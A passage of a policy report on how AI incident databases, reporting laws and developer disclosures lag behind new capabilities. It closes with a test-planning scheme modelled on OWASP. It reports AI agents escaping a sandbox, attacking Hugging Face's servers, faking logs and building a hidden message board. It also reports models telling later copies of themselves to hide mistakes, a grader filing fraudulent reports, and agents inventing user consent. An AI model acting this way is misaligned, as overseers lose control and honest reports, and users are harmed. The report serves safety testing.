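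Developers sometimes do little to revise the risks they list for their own models. Rao and colleagues found 64,116 model descriptions on Hugging Face with a section on risks, but 96% of those sections were exact copies of others, and 52,983 were the unfilled template. The share of all descriptions with a distinct section on risks fell from about 1% in October 2022 to 0.6% in July 2024, even though the models had become much more capable. Most of these developers are small and have no safety team, so the figures do not describe practice at the leading companies.

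Under the EU code, developers should review their safety frameworks at least once a year. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that the best models can complete grows about tenfold a year, so a threshold that looked demanding at one review could be out of date well before the next. Developers can reduce this problem by writing tests that cover a wide range of difficulty, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend, so that the same tests remain useful as models improve. But harder tests will not reveal a kind of harm that is missing from the list of categories.

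Shevlane and colleagues recommend watching how people use a model after release and designing new tests based on what they do. A company that had followed this advice after the Replika episode in 2023 could have added the withdrawal of a companion to its list of risks. It could then have tested longer notice periods or a gradual change with a small group of users, two years before far more people grieved over GPT-4o.

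## Recording danger before harm occurs

A company can't watch how people use a model until it has released it, but dangers can sometimes be recorded before then. Some collections include dangers that have hurt nobody, and California now requires developers to report certain dangers before anyone is harmed. If these records include new capabilities early enough, much of the lag comes from counting only realised harm rather than from relying on records.

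### Issues and hazards

AIID's editors keep dangers of this kind in a separate collection of "issues". McGregor and colleagues give three examples of news stories that did not qualify as incidents. One described an AI "prosecutor" in China, which the editors thought was bound to cause harm but had not yet done so. Another warned about deepfakes in internet relationships without giving a specific case. The third reported that small changes to street signs could fool image recognition software, a weakness nobody had exploited.

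The street-sign story is the most useful to a tester, who could put similar marks on a sign and see whether a car still stops. It was also available as soon as researchers published their result. But the MIT tracker classifies only AIID's incidents, so issues, such as reports of unexploited weaknesses, don't change its counts and have little influence on the categories that testers use.

The OECD records hazards in the same monitor as incidents, and some entries come directly from laboratory research. For example, *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (OECD, 2025) covers OpenAI's finding that flawed training data could give a model a harmful "persona". The researchers also identified features inside the model linked to toxic output. A tester who read the entry in June 2025 could have added a check for such personas without waiting for someone to be harmed.

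The OECD defines hazards so broadly that its monitor mixes precise findings with general warnings. The monitor also relies on news coverage, so it will miss a capability that a developer keeps secret.

### What the law requires

A reporting law can reach dangers that journalists don't know about. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

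- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

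Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The European Union's AI Act instead defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property, and leaves out near misses. The reporting deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

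The definitions suggest the following treatment of four invented events, assuming that each law covers the system involved.

| Event | AIID | OECD | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers show that a model could break into a hospital's network | Issue | Hazard | No report | No report |
| A model in training hides its actions from its developer's monitors | Issue at most | Hazard | Report if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No report |
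| An agent copies a company's private files | Incident | Probably an incident | No report, unless the deception clause applies | Report only if the harm is serious or breaches protected rights |
| An agent escapes its developer's control and cuts a hospital's power, and a patient dies | Incident | Incident | Report | Report |

California's law did not require a report of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says no report was required because the attack killed or injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

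There is still room to argue that the clause applied, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Mission Local also reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which could count as deceiving the developer. But that argument would still require showing a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law does not specify how large an increase is material.

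The law had a category for developers losing control of a model, but it made such cases reportable only after a death or injury, so having the category in advance did not help. From January 2027, a state department must every year recommend any updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but this requirement does not include the definition of a critical safety incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has since asked for stricter rules.

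Even when a developer files a report, testers elsewhere may learn little from it. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish its first summary, which will anonymise and combine the information, in 2027 at the earliest. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal a new capability before release, but they are also confidential.

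### What developers choose to publish

OpenAI began publishing individual cases of misbehaviour more systematically after outsiders found one that it had not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had been writing to the site. A day after the researchers published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

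The framework appeared later in September 2026, along with six cases. Most of these came from development and testing, according to Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*. OpenAI had added more by mid-October, when Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases.

Some cases involved models the public had never used. When a model works on a long task, it may write a summary of its progress and continue from that. One unreleased model wrote 27 such summaries that included instructions to disregard its normal constraints. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote instructions to hide mistakes from the user. IT-Online cites, as an example, an instruction to invent missing historical data without disclosing it.

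Another developer could turn this into a test by giving a model a task long enough to need several summaries and planting an error halfway through. Testers would then check the summaries for any instruction to conceal the error. A developer working from an incident database would probably not think of this test, because users who see only the finished work can't report problems in the summaries.

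OpenAI prioritises new mechanisms, important changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. That suits people who maintain categories, since a tenth example of a familiar failure adds little to a taxonomy. Because of this selection, nobody can use the collection to estimate how common a problem is, and OpenAI says so too, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

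The disclosures can come before a model's release, and in that sense they are earlier than an incident database, but they still take time. The discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* imply that OpenAI published at least three of the first six cases 114 days after finding them. The four cases it added in mid-October had all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

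Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. The framework is voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), so OpenAI can withhold cases.

A company can also have an early warning without recognising it. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. This was 60 days before agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know that the agents had built a message board.

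So OpenAI had evidence of the danger about six weeks before the harm. That evidence might have reached the right people if there had been an internal category for unauthorised communication between agents, with a rule about whom to tell.

### Scoring behaviour instead of damage

METR catalogued 44 agent incidents without requiring that anyone be hurt. It scored each case on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the task to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down.

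These scales let a tester follow a danger as it grows. In the June 2026 version, 25 of the 44 cases involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. A tester could reasonably have decided to check for log tampering next. By mid-July, agents in the Hugging Face attack had faked parts of their logs.

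How early the catalogue can record an incident depends on METR's access to companies' models and reports. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it, two came anonymously from companies, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Another 21 came from system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about its new models, so nearly half the catalogue comes from what one company chose to publish. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch.

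METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, but included only the most interesting of them in its catalogue. It also excluded evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The catalogue is a good source of ideas for tests, but the number of cases in each tier is weak evidence of how often agents behave that way.

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, looks for cases in which AI systems acted against their users' intentions. It uses conversations and command records that people have posted on X, so it does not need a developer's cooperation. Its researchers searched more than 183,000 of these transcripts and found 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives a total of 1,664 by August. In some cases, agents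 invented a user's consent or imitated the user's writing style to produce destructive commands.

The number of cases per month rose 4.9-fold over the first six months, while the number of posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold. Greater public interest therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. But more people were also using agents, so the average agent had not necessarily become less trustworthy. The monthly count then almost doubled from June to July, reaching 306. Publicity about the Hugging Face attack may have contributed to that jump by encouraging people to post their own experiences.

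The observatory can detect a new behaviour within days of release, well before it causes serious damage, but only if a user notices the behaviour and posts the evidence publicly. It therefore misses cases where an agent successfully deceives its user, as well as anything that happens only inside a company.

### How software security adjusts for old data

None of these sources specifies how much time a tester should spend on a danger with few or no recorded victims. Software security has a practical answer. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a list of risk categories published by the software security non-profit OWASP, draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications, but it describes examining these data as "essentially looking into the past". Researchers first have to discover a weakness and work out how to test for it, and building that test into the tools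 that companies use can then take from weeks to years.

OWASP therefore chooses eight of the ten categories from the data and two from a survey of people who build and protect software. It measures each weakness in the data by the share of tested applications that contain it at least once. An application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four, so a single badly written program can't dominate the results.

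Half of survey respondents ranked software supply-chain failures as their top concern, according to SC Media. In a supply-chain attack, somebody tampers with a component or tool that many other programs use. The category had the fewest occurrences in OWASP's data but the highest average scores for how easily attackers could exploit the weaknesses and how much damage they could do. OWASP placed it third on the list.

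The low count of supply-chain failures seems to reflect limited testing more than safety. OWASP attributes the category's small presence in the data to the difficulty of testing for it. Socket, a security company, reports that these failures appeared in an average of 5.19% of tested applications, compared with 3.73% for broken access control, which OWASP ranks first. The category's high severity scores are uncertain, however, because Socket counts only 11 published vulnerabilities behind it, and one unusually serious case could change the average substantially.

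OWASP counts failures to log suspicious events and alert someone to them among the risks that may never show up properly in the data. Respondents have again voted this category onto the OWASP list. An automated test can check whether an application accepts a malicious command, but it has more trouble checking whether anyone would have noticed it.

This precedent supports using expert judgement to correct for old data, though OWASP gives no measure of whether its survey choices led testers to more serious problems. AI testers would also have to work faster than OWASP, which published its previous list in 2021.

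### A plan for 100 test-days

Suppose a company has 100 days of testing before it releases an office assistant that handles invoices, with a second AI agent checking its work. Using OWASP's proportions, the company could spend 80 days on eight categories built from incidents and 20 on two capabilities that evaluations have recently revealed. This adapts OWASP's method, which reserves places on a list rather than testing time.

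Using what was public by late October 2026, the plan might look like this:

| Category | Basis | Days |
|---|---|---:|
| Fraud and impersonation | Incidents | 15 |
| Destructive mistakes with no attacker | Incidents | 15 |
| Instructions that an attacker hides in documents | Incidents | 12 |
| Leaks of private data | Incidents | 10 |
| Invented facts | Incidents | 10 |
| Agents acting together without permission | Incidents | 8 |
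| Unfair treatment of customers | Incidents | 5 |
| Errors that human supervisors miss | Incidents | 5 |
| Summaries that tell the model to hide mistakes | Evaluations | 10 |
| False reports from an AI checker | Evaluations | 10 |

The company would set the first eight figures based on how severe each harm could be, how well it fits the product, and how often it appears in the records. Most of the categories name a mechanism, much as OWASP prefers root causes to symptoms where it can.

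Both reserved categories come from OpenAI's disclosures. The false-report category is based on a case on 6 October, when a model that OpenAI was using as an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. The office assistant similarly uses an agent for checking, so a false report from that agent could let a wrong payment through.

The company could accept a capability for the reserve only if somebody has demonstrated it since the last review, the team can describe how it could lead to harm in this product, and no existing category already leads to a suitable test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a similar way to recognise early evidence. Its first warning level above normal covers signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations. The level rises after isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that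 point to the same danger.

Ten days is enough for a useful first test. The team could spend four days building the tasks and six days running 50 attempts a day, for a total of 300. If none fails, the team can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on similar tasks is below 1%, by the same rule used for an incident count of zero. But if the assistant handled 10,000 such tasks a day, a rate just below 1% would still allow almost 100 failures a day, so the team would have reason to keep monitoring the product after release.

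The company would then review the plan at each release and could move categories within it. For example, unauthorised communication between agents would have belonged in the reserve in June 2026, if OpenAI had shared what its team noticed in May. After the attack on Hugging Face, it would have moved to the part of the plan built from incidents, freeing ten days for something newer.

Reserving 20 days has a cost, because the company could have spent them on familiar harms. Suppose those days would have prevented $200,000 in losses from known problems. Suppose also that the reserved tests have a 50% chance of catching a new problem that would otherwise cost $8 million. The reserve is worthwhile if the chance that the new problem exists is above 5%:

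$200,000 ÷ (0.5 × $8,000,000) = 0.05

Nobody has a reliable figure for that chance, so the calculation cannot prove that 20 days is right. The main reason to fix a share is to prevent managers from cutting the uncertain tests whenever time runs short. A company whose product has barely changed could reasonably reserve less, while one giving an agent access to bank accounts for the first time might reserve more.

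### Who votes, and when a category leaves

Any system of reserved places gives power to the people who choose what fills them. Kapernikov, an engineering company, reports that 221 practitioners answered OWASP's survey, so the half who ranked supply-chain failures first were about 110 people. An AI survey could also be biased, because the people who know most about new capabilities often work for the developers. They may have commercial reasons to play down a danger in their own products or to emphasise one that a competitor handles badly.

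A company could reduce this problem by including outside evaluators and customers, and by publishing how each group voted. It should also ask people who deal with harm after it happens, such as fraud investigators and counsellors. Even a mixed panel may choose whatever was in the news that month, so voters should have to describe how the harm could happen and propose a test.

Developers of the most capable models need to review their harm categories before they first let a new model use tools unsupervised. A review at release would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, which agents carried out during internal testing. For a company that only buys models, a review of its categories at each release is more reasonable.

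Removing a category from the reserve is harder than adding one. A lack of incidents doesn't show that a category is safe to remove, because a new capability may not have been used enough to cause any. But if a company starts with two reserved categories, adds one at each release and never removes any, ten categories will share the 20 days after eight more releases. Each would get two days of running tests, enough for only 100 attempts, so even a test with no failures could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%.

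One solution is to make every place expire at the next review unless somebody presents new evidence. The team should also find out why the model passed. If it lacked the skill to cause the harm, a later model may gain it, so the team should keep a short version of the test and run it on each new model. If the model had the skill and still behaved well in two successive releases, the team could move the test into a broader category and free the place.

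OWASP did something similar with server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests for them. OWASP gave it its own category in 2021, then merged it into broken access control in the 2025 list. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents used this method to reach the internet. A tester using the 2025 list could still have found the weakness under the broader category, but might not have looked for it if OWASP had dropped it.
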